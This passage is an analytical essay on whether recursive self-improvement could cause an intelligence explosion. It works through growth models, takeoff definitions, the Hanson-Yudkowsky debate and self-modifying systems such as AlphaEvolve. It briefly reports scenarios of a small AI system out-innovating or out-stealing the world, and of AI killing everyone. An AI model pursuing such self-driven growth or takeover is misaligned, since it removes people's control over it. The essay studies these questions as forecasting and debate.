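### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human intelligence, and that intelligence can be measured. He denies that machine intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he thinks several familiar obstacles make such growth unlikely.

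Stronger claims carry a heavier burden of proof. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues consider requires efficiency to double eight or nine times. That is a much weaker claim than saying machines will come to exceed people as much as people exceed mice. AI researchers don't dismiss the stronger idea, either. In a survey cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence. But a survey can't supply the missing evidence, and the estimates of r are not extraordinary evidence for any claim.

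**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet the growth of crop yields slowed by 15 percent. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

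The economists' model already includes this difficulty, and r measures whether a growing workforce can overcome it. In Thorstad's own example of chips, research effort doubled about four times from 1971 to 2014, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That implies an r of about 5, even though economists single out the field for its falling research productivity. The figure isn't directly comparable with those for AI, because the effort includes spending on equipment as well as on researchers. But it shows that research can become much less productive while returns stay far above the threshold.

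The reply doesn't establish that r would stay above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. Thorstad's argument is strongest against the later doublings, for which past data are least informative.

**Bottlenecks.** If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad concludes that one component that is hard to improve is enough to hold up self-improvement. His examples are search algorithms, which may already be close to the best possible, and physical work such as mining and building factories.

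A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and the part of the work that can't be sped up can shrink. If it fell from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Millions of extra copies of an AI can't remove a bottleneck if none of them can do the task that causes it, so an explosion needs gains in capability to keep pace with gains in efficiency. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

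Progress in one kind of research can also make up for slow progress in another. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) study this feedback in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks resist automation.

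Software and hardware can accelerate together even if neither would alone. As a simplified example, suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, both below the threshold for acceleration. Better software lets each chip run more AI researchers, and better hardware gives them more computing power, so the workforce grows with the product of the two. If every doubling of research in both sectors multiplies software efficiency by 2^0.7 and hardware by 2^0.5, it multiplies the workforce by 2^1.2. The combined r is therefore 1.2, which is above the threshold.

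This route lacks the software loop's main advantage, speed. Developers can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Davidson and his co-authors give conditions for an explosion but don't show that the world meets them. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

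Thorstad points out that chips face physical limits, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and circuits overheat if they take too much power. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. He also warns against projecting rapid growth far into the future. A 1960 model fitted past world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Current projections have the population levelling off at around 11 billion.

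Better software doesn't need smaller transistors, so these limits on chips don't directly stop the software loop. Software must have limits too, but they may be far away. Davidson and Houlden assume that, once AI has automated AI research, software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient. The range is so wide because little is known about where the limits are. Ord adds that a model of explosive growth can be useful even if it eventually fails, as long as it fits for a large part of the growth. But as the population model shows, such a model can fit well without indicating when it will fail.

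Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even an explosion in efficiency might make machines only modestly more intelligent.

Part of this result comes from the choice of measure. On the chess rating scale, every 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. But Thorstad is right that efficiency and intelligence differ. Ord makes a similar point about recent economic models. In these models, A measures how much AI work the chips can do, so they describe a "labour explosion". He regards this as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

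Diminishing returns of this kind wouldn't by themselves prevent acceleration. Suppose each tenfold gain in efficiency raises intelligence by a step of the same size. If r stays above 1, the tenfold gains and the steps both come faster and faster. The number of steps available then limits the total gain in intelligence. On Davidson and Houlden's assumption, there would be between 6 and 16 steps. Nobody knows whether 6 steps would take a machine from human level to superintelligence or only make it a somewhat better researcher.

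## The strict sense: acceleration without limit in a finite time

If the returns parameter r stayed above 1 forever, software efficiency would double infinitely many times within a finite period. A singularity in the strict sense requires this kind of growth. The idea is older than the economists' models, and its simplest version is about the speed of computers.

### The speed explosion

In a 1996 online article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two "subjective years" of work. A subjective year is the amount of thinking a human researcher does in a year, so a machine that thinks twice as fast as a person completes one in six months.

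The process starts when machines match human chip designers and take over their work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Call the total S. The terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. Speed therefore goes to infinity four years after machines reach the human level.

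Yudkowsky used this argument against Hanson on a mailing list in November 1996. Hanson had pointed out that making a mind smarter might get harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. If speed doubled on schedule, he would be right about any task that takes a finite amount of thinking. But designing faster chips is also a task, and the schedule depends on the assumption that it doesn't get harder. Hanson told Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

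Even if each doubling takes more thinking than the last, the total time stays finite as long as the thinking needed grows by a constant factor of less than two per doubling. By Thorstad's figures, chip research rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 15 percent per doubling. At that rate the limit moves only from 4 years to 4.7. A weaker assumption than constant difficulty is that thinking alone can produce a faster chip.

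Chalmers credits the speed explosion to an earlier paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff's mathematics is actually about a growing population of machine researchers, not about faster thinking. He wrote two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and the constant A, about 0.173, makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size. In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes x grow faster, so when c reaches 2, the doubling time falls from four years to two.

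Any positive rate of spending then leads to infinity. Solomonoff supposed that 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 million and that people would spend $10 million a year, which gives an R of 0.1 and puts the infinity about 11 years away. A tenth of that spending puts it a little over 21 years away. Most of the growth comes very late. In the 11-year case, the community takes more than five years to double, reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the end, and reaches a hundred times six weeks before it. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought a hundredfold increase very likely.

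### The same machines on two timetables

Chalmers combines the two kinds of explosion in a thought experiment where each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. Changing only the speed shows why the two are independent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations. These take 98 years if every designer works at human speed, but just under four if speed doubles each generation. The designers do 98 subjective years of work in both cases and the last machine is equally intelligent, so faster hardware changes only when it arrives.

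Both timetables fit the moderate sense of "singularity" as Chalmers defined it in 2010, because each machine creates a more intelligent one until the machines are far more intelligent than people. Ninety-eight years may be too slow to count as "rapid", a word Chalmers added to the definition in his reply. Neither timetable reaches a singularity in the strict sense if it ends at the 49th machine, since 49 finite steps give a finite result.

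The strict sense requires the series of generations to continue forever and its total time to be finite. This can happen even if speed doesn't double each time. If the first generation took two years and each machine were only 10 percent faster than the last, infinitely many generations would fit into 22 years. But it is not enough for each generation to be shorter than the one before. Suppose each generation takes two years divided by its number: two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on. The first 49 generations take about nine years and progress never stops accelerating, but the total time grows without limit. Intelligence eventually passes any given level, but it is finite on every date.

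### Type I and Type II growth explosions

The software model in the previous section produces the same kind of finite total. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.891 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all of them together take

1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2 years

The first ten doublings take 6.3 of these years, and the infinitely many others take the remaining 2.9. The total depends heavily on r. It is 3.6 years if r is 1.9, 31 years if r is 1.05 and 146 years if r is 1.01. If r is exactly 1, there is no finite total. The estimates of r are far too rough to separate 1.01 from 1, so even if the model were perfect, nobody could use them to tell whether growth would become infinite in a finite time.

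*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a "Type II" explosion, the only kind that corresponds to the strict sense of "singularity", output becomes infinite in a finite time.

A Type I explosion occurs in their model when machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady pace. Part of the economy's growth rate is then proportional to the level of technology. Suppose this part starts at 2 percent a year and technology doubles every 35 years. It reaches 4 percent after 35 years and about 2,000 percent after 350 years, which is still finite.

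If machines also do all the research, the explosion can become Type II. Aghion and colleagues explain the reason with a simpler equation for the level of technology, A:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of technology, A, is A^φ here. If φ (phi) is zero, the growth rate is constant, and if φ is negative, it falls as technology advances. If φ is positive, better technology raises the growth rate, and A becomes infinite at time 1/(φ × A₀^φ), where A₀ is its starting level. With φ = 1 and A₀ = 0.1, growth starts at 10 percent a year and becomes infinite after ten years. Apart from a constant, the software model is this equation with φ = 1 − 1/r, so r = 1.2 gives φ = 1/6.

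Output can become infinite even if machines don't do every task. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and output becomes infinite if new ideas raise it strongly enough. Jones has since marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. The example also assumes that a plentiful input can partly make up for a scarce one. If it can't, scarce human labour limits output until machines do every task.

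Infinite intelligence does not guarantee infinite output. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that raises productivity without limit, but only at some tasks. If the other tasks are essential and nobody can raise productivity at them much, output stays finite. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls such tasks "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

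Aghion and colleagues think Vinge was predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. That seems doubtful for Vinge, who compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody can see inside one. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* lists both types among the possible effects of AI, along with a permanent rise in the growth rate and even a fall in it.

### Infinity as a sign that a model has failed

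Solomonoff warned that when infinities like his occur in science, they usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". His equations assume that computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially. He pointed out that this had happened only because engineers repeatedly found radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

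A model that predicts infinite growth by a certain date can fail long before that date, as did the population model that Thorstad cites. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 population estimates, and in the 1970s and 1980s their curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections. The population began to fall below the curve around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted date.

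The growth had stopped because people were having fewer children, not because it had reached a physical limit. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper came out that von Foerster had not taken the infinity literally. There are two separate reasons to distrust the end of such a curve, since physics rules out the infinity and something ordinary may bend the curve decades earlier.

### What would break the series

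In Yudkowsky's series, the designer of the 49th machine would work 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times as fast as a person and would have to finish the design in about a fifth of a microsecond. The series would break down before that point for several reasons.

The first is energy. If each operation kept using the same amount of energy, a machine that began at one kilowatt would by then need more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. More efficient computers would postpone the problem. But Aghion and colleagues note that power plants have improved only modestly while computing speed rose about a hundred billionfold, and that thermodynamics limits how much of a fuel's heat any plant can turn into work. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, but he expects the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of machines. That would be enough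 for a singularity in the moderate sense but not in the strict one.

Signals inside a computer also can't travel faster than light. For a designer running at 280 trillion times human speed, light would travel about a nanometre, the width of a few atoms, in what felt like a thousandth of a second. Parts of its mind farther apart than that couldn't exchange signals in that time. Making the computer smaller shortens the distances, but components can't be smaller than atoms.

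Engineers can avoid some of this delay by running more processors at once. Aghion and colleagues describe a gain, from the wartime computer Colossus to a Chinese supercomputer of 2016, that amounts to about 37 doublings in 73 years. That is close to Yudkowsky's two years per doubling, but modern supercomputers get much of their speed from huge numbers of processors. More processors can run more researchers without making any one of them think faster. The result would be closer to Solomonoff's growing community than to a speed explosion.

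A new chip design speeds up nothing until a factory has produced the chip, and a faster-thinking designer doesn't speed up the factory's chemical and mechanical steps. In the 1996 exchange, Eugene Leitl told Yudkowsky that chip making would soon reach the limits of its methods. He added that the rate at which computers could fetch data from memory was hardly rising, so faster processors would spend more of their time waiting for data.

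Better software doesn't need a factory, but developers still have to test it. Experiments on physical materials take as long as the materials take to react. A given training run, by contrast, finishes sooner on faster chips or with a better method. But so far laboratories have used much of their extra computing power to train larger models, and the biggest runs still take months.

### What a ceiling leaves standing

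Any minimum time per generation, even one second, rules out the strict sense, because infinitely many generations would then take infinite time. Any maximum speed rules it out too. The effect on the moderate sense depends on the size of the limit. The table applies several limits to the same 49 generations, each needing two subjective years of design work.

| Speed and delays | Time for 49 generations | Time for infinitely many |
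|---|---|---|
| Speed never changes | 98 years | No finite total |
| Speed doubles each generation, without limit | Just under 4 years | 4 years |
| Speed doubles until it is about 1,000 times the human level | About 4 years and 1 month | No finite total |
| Speed doubles without limit, but each generation also needs 3 months for training and tests | About 16 years | No finite total |
| Speed doubles without limit, but each generation also needs a year for making chips | About 53 years | No finite total |

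A limit on speed makes little difference if the limit is high. If speed stops increasing after ten doublings, two subjective years take about 17 hours, so the other 39 generations need only another month. A fixed delay in each generation matters much more. If the delay is a year, even infinitely fast thinking would save only half of the original 98 years.

Physical limits are therefore a decisive objection to the strict sense but only a weak one to the moderate sense. Chalmers sees some reason to think that speed and intelligence might both rise to those limits. But the moderate sense depends on intelligence continuing to increase for 49 generations, and facts about clock speeds can't establish that it will.

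### Takeoff speeds and dates

Debates about how suddenly advanced AI will arrive usually use the term "takeoff" rather than "singularity." According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By this standard, Yudkowsky's four-year series is only a moderate takeoff, although it ends in infinity.

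Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. A slow takeoff can still end in a strict singularity. Suppose world output doubles in 15 years, then in 7.5, 3.75, 1.9, 0.9 and so on. The third doubling meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, and output becomes infinite after 30 years.

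A "hard takeoff" is a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, and a "soft" one is gradual. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, points out that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast. Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely. A hard takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since human developers might make a sudden leap on their own.

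Yudkowsky objects that Christiano misdescribes the other side's view. In the future Yudkowsky mainly expects, the economy grows at 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds, so growth never reaches 3,000 percent a year. That would count as a fast takeoff only because no four-year doubling came first. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that gradual progress can also be hard to see in world output. If an AI sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and grows tenfold every year, total output rises by only about 10 percent over the first two years, then multiplies more than fivefold in the fourth, without any jump in the technology.

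None of these definitions includes a starting date. Chalmers's premises allow centuries for human-level AI to arrive, and Yudkowsky's four years begin only when it does. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would occur by 2021, but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky marked the article obsolete and no longer endorsed the estimate or the argument from hardware trends.

Solomonoff's 11 years begin even later, once the machine researchers he could afford would match the whole human community. He thought the general theory of problem solving needed for such machines might take from one to 50 years to develop. In an afterthought, he added that he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, though he suspected that an opposite error offset this. With costs halving every four years, the first error alone would delay the start by 6 to 13 years.

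## How recursion differs from ordinary technological progress

People have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age. A smith makes a hammer with a hammer, and engineers design new computers on old ones. This process has not yet caused an intelligence explosion, even if it counts as recursive self-improvement. If it doesn't count, a machine that designs a better machine must differ in some way from a hammer that helps to make a better hammer.

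*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this difference in 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself extremely fast. Some readers thought there was no deep difference. One of them, Tim Tyler, was willing to defend the view that Moore's law is already a process of self-improvement, in which each generation of computers speeds up work on the next.

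### Four tests

Good's argument and the 2008 debate suggest four questions to ask about any supposed case of recursive self-improvement:

1. Is the product itself a designer? A hammer shapes metal, but it has no part in deciding what the next hammer should look like.
2. Does the improvement raise the ability to improve? A program that gets better at chess doesn't thereby get better at writing chess programs. Good drew this distinction in 1959.
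3. Does the gain pass through the system itself, or do people have to make use of it first? A faster computer helps a chip designer only to the extent that she was waiting for her computer.
4. Does the cycle repeat without fading at once? An improvement that leads to one further improvement and then stops will not cause an explosion.

Whether a cycle keeps going is a quantitative question, like whether the returns parameter r is above 1. The other questions concern the loop's structure, and a well-structured loop can still fade.

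EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, is an example of recursive self-improvement. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for inventing new rules, and it could apply these to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and developed a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. It designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game Traveller, although it had never played against a person. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even though Lenat removed its bad rules, and eventually he could not get it to improve further.

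### Engelbart and the UberTool

In November 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. Tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. He accepted that such cycles are real and contribute to economic growth. If a cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot, the set can improve very quickly. But he thought these "storms" of mutual improvement usually ran out soon, and that no more than three in human history had been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to keep its improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

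The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would help people develop better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had the right idea long before almost anyone else, and a skilled team worked on it for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

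Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. A good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of toolmakers and users. Hanson asked why anyone who rejects the UberTool plan should expect a small team of AI minds to carry it out.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have left the rest of the world behind, but attributed this to Engelbart's tools being "insufficiently recursive". A computer mouse can't design a better mouse, so people still had to do most of the work of improving computers, and the gain that Engelbart could reinvest was small.

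Yudkowsky's first reason is that computers help with the visible part of intellectual work, such as typing and rearranging text, while most of the effort goes into having the ideas. If Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into working the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 percent. His second reason is that a small team gets nearly all its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it depends on, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent.

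Yudkowsky suggested that a computer gave its user an advantage of about 10 percent. Hanson found this hard to believe, and asked whether an office worker with modern software was really only 10 percent more productive than one in the 1950s, even at creating better software. Yudkowsky replied that he cared about improvements that people could reinvest in further improvements, not ordinary office work. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

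Yudkowsky and Hanson agree about Engelbart more than their exchange suggests. Both think that no single toolmaker can race ahead of the rest as long as progress depends on many thousands of engineers. They disagree about whether an AI could do those engineers' work itself. Yudkowsky thinks this limit would not apply to an UberTool that was a mind able to take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual labour. Hanson thinks the small insights would still have to come from a large community, even if many of its members were machines.

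In his later book *The Age of Em*, which Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson described the "local explosion" that he doubted. In this scenario, a single AI system and a small supporting team start with tiny resources by world standards. They find one big innovation in the system's design, which quickly leads them to several related ones, and the system becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined.

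Good's mechanism doesn't require one small team to take over. Each generation of machines could come from a different company, with ideas leaking freely between them, and the result would still be an intelligence explosion in the moderate sense. Hanson's point about the community of toolmakers therefore counts heavily against such a takeover, but it counts against Good only if a community of machines would also run short of insights.

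### The part that stays the same

Yudkowsky needed to explain what would be new about an AI that did the engineers' work. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he describes several ways in which steady effort can produce sudden jumps:

- A cascade is a series of different improvements, each of which opens the way to the next. Farming let people settle and trade repeatedly, which led to records of debt and so to writing.
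- A cycle is a process that feeds its output back in as input, again and again. The chain reaction in Fermi's uranium pile is one. Fermi calculated that it would sustain itself once his team had added the 57th layer, although that layer was much like the 56th.
- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did.

All of these occur in ordinary technological progress. Insights can cascade, but they don't strictly cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful. An AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, either. Yudkowsky therefore didn't expect a self-improving AI to grow as smoothly as a chain reaction. He suggested looking at the process as a whole and asking how many further improvements each improvement leads to on average.

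Recursion, which he discussed in the next post, is different because the improvement changes whatever is doing the improving. He had explained in June 2008 why he thought this was so rare. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than it is, but cats don't make it work any better. Cells, DNA and sexual reproduction are among the few products of evolution that did change how evolution works, and biologists divide the history of life around them.

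Human science and technology build on earlier work, but the brain that produces them has hardly changed since the invention of farming. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level, meaning that its discoveries don't change its design. The first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not become a perfect reasoner by doing so, and no training in clear thinking can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein.

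An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such level, because it could redesign every part of itself that did the designing. It would still run on fixed machine code and obey the laws of physics, but Yudkowsky thought this didn't matter because neither does any designing.

Hanson asked why only changes to the structure of minds should count as recursive. He pointed out that many important innovations let people change things they previously had to accept, and that each of these makes further growth easier. Yudkowsky had already conceded that writing and science affect how people think, though only shallowly compared with the brain itself.

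The difference is therefore one of degree, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. A series of drugs that each added five IQ points would alter the protected level, the part that does the designing, but only slightly. Yudkowsky could believe that the world economy would then double about every seven years, roughly twice as fast as Hanson's estimate for 2008. That would be an extraordinary boom, but hardly an explosion. An explosion requires a change to the protected level that is large and leads to further changes.

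### Spending the interest

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky explains the strength of a feedback loop with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend tells him about compound interest, so he buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the interest too. After t years he has earned 100,500 × t dollars instead of 100,000 × t. He has used his earnings to raise his earning power, but the graph of his total earnings is still a straight line, only slightly steeper.

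Now suppose he has $100,000 in bonds that pay 5 percent, and reinvests four-fifths of the interest. His holding grows by 4 percent a year:

100,000 × 1.04ᵗ

It doubles in about 18 years and is seven times its original size after 50, because each gain now increases the gains that follow it.

The story also suggests an experiment in which we give the investor an extra $10,000 and see what happens to his income in later years. If he buys $100 of bonds every year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference to his income. If he always invests half of any money he finds, the windfall raises his income by $250 a year, and investing part of that raises it further.

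Yudkowsky applied the same thought experiment to chip design. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using computers from 1998, or computers from 2018 that were sealed so that they couldn't copy the technology. He guessed that neither would make much difference, because Intel's progress depended mainly on its engineers and factories. Computing power might double every 19 months with the older computers, or every 17 with the newer ones, instead of every 18.

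Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and admitted that he was guessing. One reader objected that nobody could design a modern processor without simulating it on a modern computer. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new kinds of chip might be harder. Even if the reader was right, that wouldn't show that faster computers speed up the work. Similarly, farmers would harvest far less without tractors, but doubling the power of every tractor would add little to the harvest.

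In Yudkowsky's speed explosion, the engineers are programs that run on the chips they design, rather than people who use computers. After six doublings in chip speed, they would think 2⁶, or 64, times as fast. Yudkowsky assumed that their tools and robots would speed up to match, so progress would also become 64 times as fast.

This version also shortens delays. Suppose computing speed has doubled eight times since the engineers moved onto the chips, and they then hit a problem that takes ten years of thought and experiment to solve. At 256 times human speed, that work takes about two weeks. As Yudkowsky said, the example isn't realistic, and it leaves out the part of an intelligence explosion he found most interesting, because the engineers get faster but not smarter.

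Hanson replied in the comments that "recursive" could mean either growth that accelerates or a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next. Under the first definition, he said, it is an open question whether engineers who run on their own chips are recursive, and under the second, whether the loop makes growth accelerate. He added that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

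A compiler, the kind of program that translates other programs into machine code, shows that Hanson was right to separate the two. An optimising compiler also makes the programs it translates run faster, and one of those programs can be the compiler itself. Usually this works only once, since the faster compiler makes exactly the same improvements as before. Yudkowsky considered a more favourable case, in which the compiler doesn't normally have time to find every improvement. If it becomes 20 percent faster, it can search further and reach 24 percent on the next pass, then 24.8 percent. The gains add up to

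0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.25

So the loop goes on forever but the compiler never becomes more than 25 percent faster than it was at the start.

Yudkowsky accepted that most loops would end this way. He said he used "recursion" for the change from progress that depends on time to progress that depends on how much has already been made. Whether that change leads to acceleration depends on the returns. This makes his position consistent, but it also means people can infer much less about a system's future from its being recursive than they often assume.

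### An economy that feeds on itself

Hanson also thought that economics could already handle self-improving AI. Economists assume that people can improve every kind of product, and they have detailed models of how they do so. He suggested treating an AI's hardware and software as "mind parts" that companies could improve, buy and sell. In his view, "exactly the debate we've been having" was about how easy it is to improve these parts and how much the improvements add to a mind's productivity.

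The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is better stated as a dispute about returns than as one about definitions. Hanson preferred to settle it with concepts that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on a new, untested theory. Yudkowsky answered that those researchers had only ever studied human beings. Neither argument settles the dispute, because economists' good evidence is about research done by minds that stay the same, and Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence about what happens when those minds change.

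He did point to one case in which minds had changed. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and very similar in design, yet people are vastly more powerful. He inferred that small improvements in a mind's design can have enormous effects.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson would be interested in examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system, and that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him. But Yudkowsky attributed the success of human brains to a cascade of improvements. If Yudkowsky was right, there may be no single big innovation of the kind Hanson was looking for, and the history of the brain could support the cascade without changing Hanson's mind.

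In 2008 Hanson wrote that after machine intelligence arrived, the world economy might double every week to every month instead of every 15 years. But he doubted that the gains would stay in one place. He thought innovations in farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier ones mainly because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky wanted to add "recursivity" to the list of things that let one competitor pull ahead, by which he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their past successes any more than teams of people with tools do.

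The 2008 forecast is also relevant to Hanson's later claim that rising IQ scores and culture would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that this would take far too long, since culture took about 100,000 years to produce a gain of that size. Hanson also suggested that faster growth, together with the rise in IQ, might produce such a gain within centuries, but Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument for "this enormous speed-up".

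To fit 100,000 years of progress into 300, culture would have to develop more than 300 times as fast. Hanson's economic forecast implies a speed-up of this order, since going from doubling every 15 years to doubling every month is a 180-fold increase, and to every week nearly 800-fold. But his forecast depends on machine intelligence, so it can't show that human culture would reach AI++ in a few centuries by itself, and Chalmers's answer stands.

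Rising IQ scores also resemble the investor who spends his interest. They rise by a steady three points per decade, as one would expect if people with higher scores were no better at raising the next generation's scores. Culture is a better example of feedback, because economic growth has accelerated over the long run. If any ordinary process resembles recursive self-improvement, it is human civilisation as a whole, which is roughly what Tyler and Hanson were saying.

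### The tests applied

The table applies the four tests to three familiar processes and four AI systems. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which exists only as a design, would rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it had proved the change worthwhile. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with trials on a coding benchmark. The hyperagents that Zhang and colleagues built in 2026 extend this approach and can also rewrite their method of improvement.

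| Process or system | Is the product a designer? | Does it get better at improving? | Does the gain pass through the system? | Does the cycle repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Only in a narrow sense: it improves programs but can't change what they do | Hardly: it makes the same improvements faster | Yes | No: it stops after one pass or soon fades |
| Computer-aided chip design | No: engineers design the next chip | A little: faster computers allow better simulations | Mostly no: engineers have to use the computers | Yes, for decades, but with ever more human research |
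| Human education | Yes: pupils can become teachers and inventors | Partly: some learn to teach or study better | Partly: it changes what a brain knows but not how it is built | Slowly: every child has to start again |
| Gödel machine | Yes | Yes, in theory | Yes | Unknown: it would have to keep finding proofs |
| AlphaEvolve | Mostly no: it produces algorithms, though some help to train its own language models | Slightly | Partly: engineers adopt the results and train the next model | Slowly: each new model takes months |
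| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes: each version can write the next | Apparently, to some extent | Yes, but the language model stays the same | For a limited number of rounds |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes: they can rewrite their method of improvement | Yes, but the language model stays the same | For a limited number of rounds |

Chip design is the most commonly cited example of recursion that is already happening, and its cycle has been repeating the longest. But much of what kept the cycle going came from outside it, because chip makers had to keep increasing their research effort. A process can repeat without driving itself, just as an investor's savings will grow every year if he keeps adding money from his salary, even if he spends all the interest.

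AlphaEvolve improved something it depends on. It found a faster way to do a calculation that Google uses to train its Gemini models, which cut the training time by about 1 percent, and AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini. This loop is real but weak. If AlphaEvolve saved another 1 percent with every new model, halving the training time would take 69 models.

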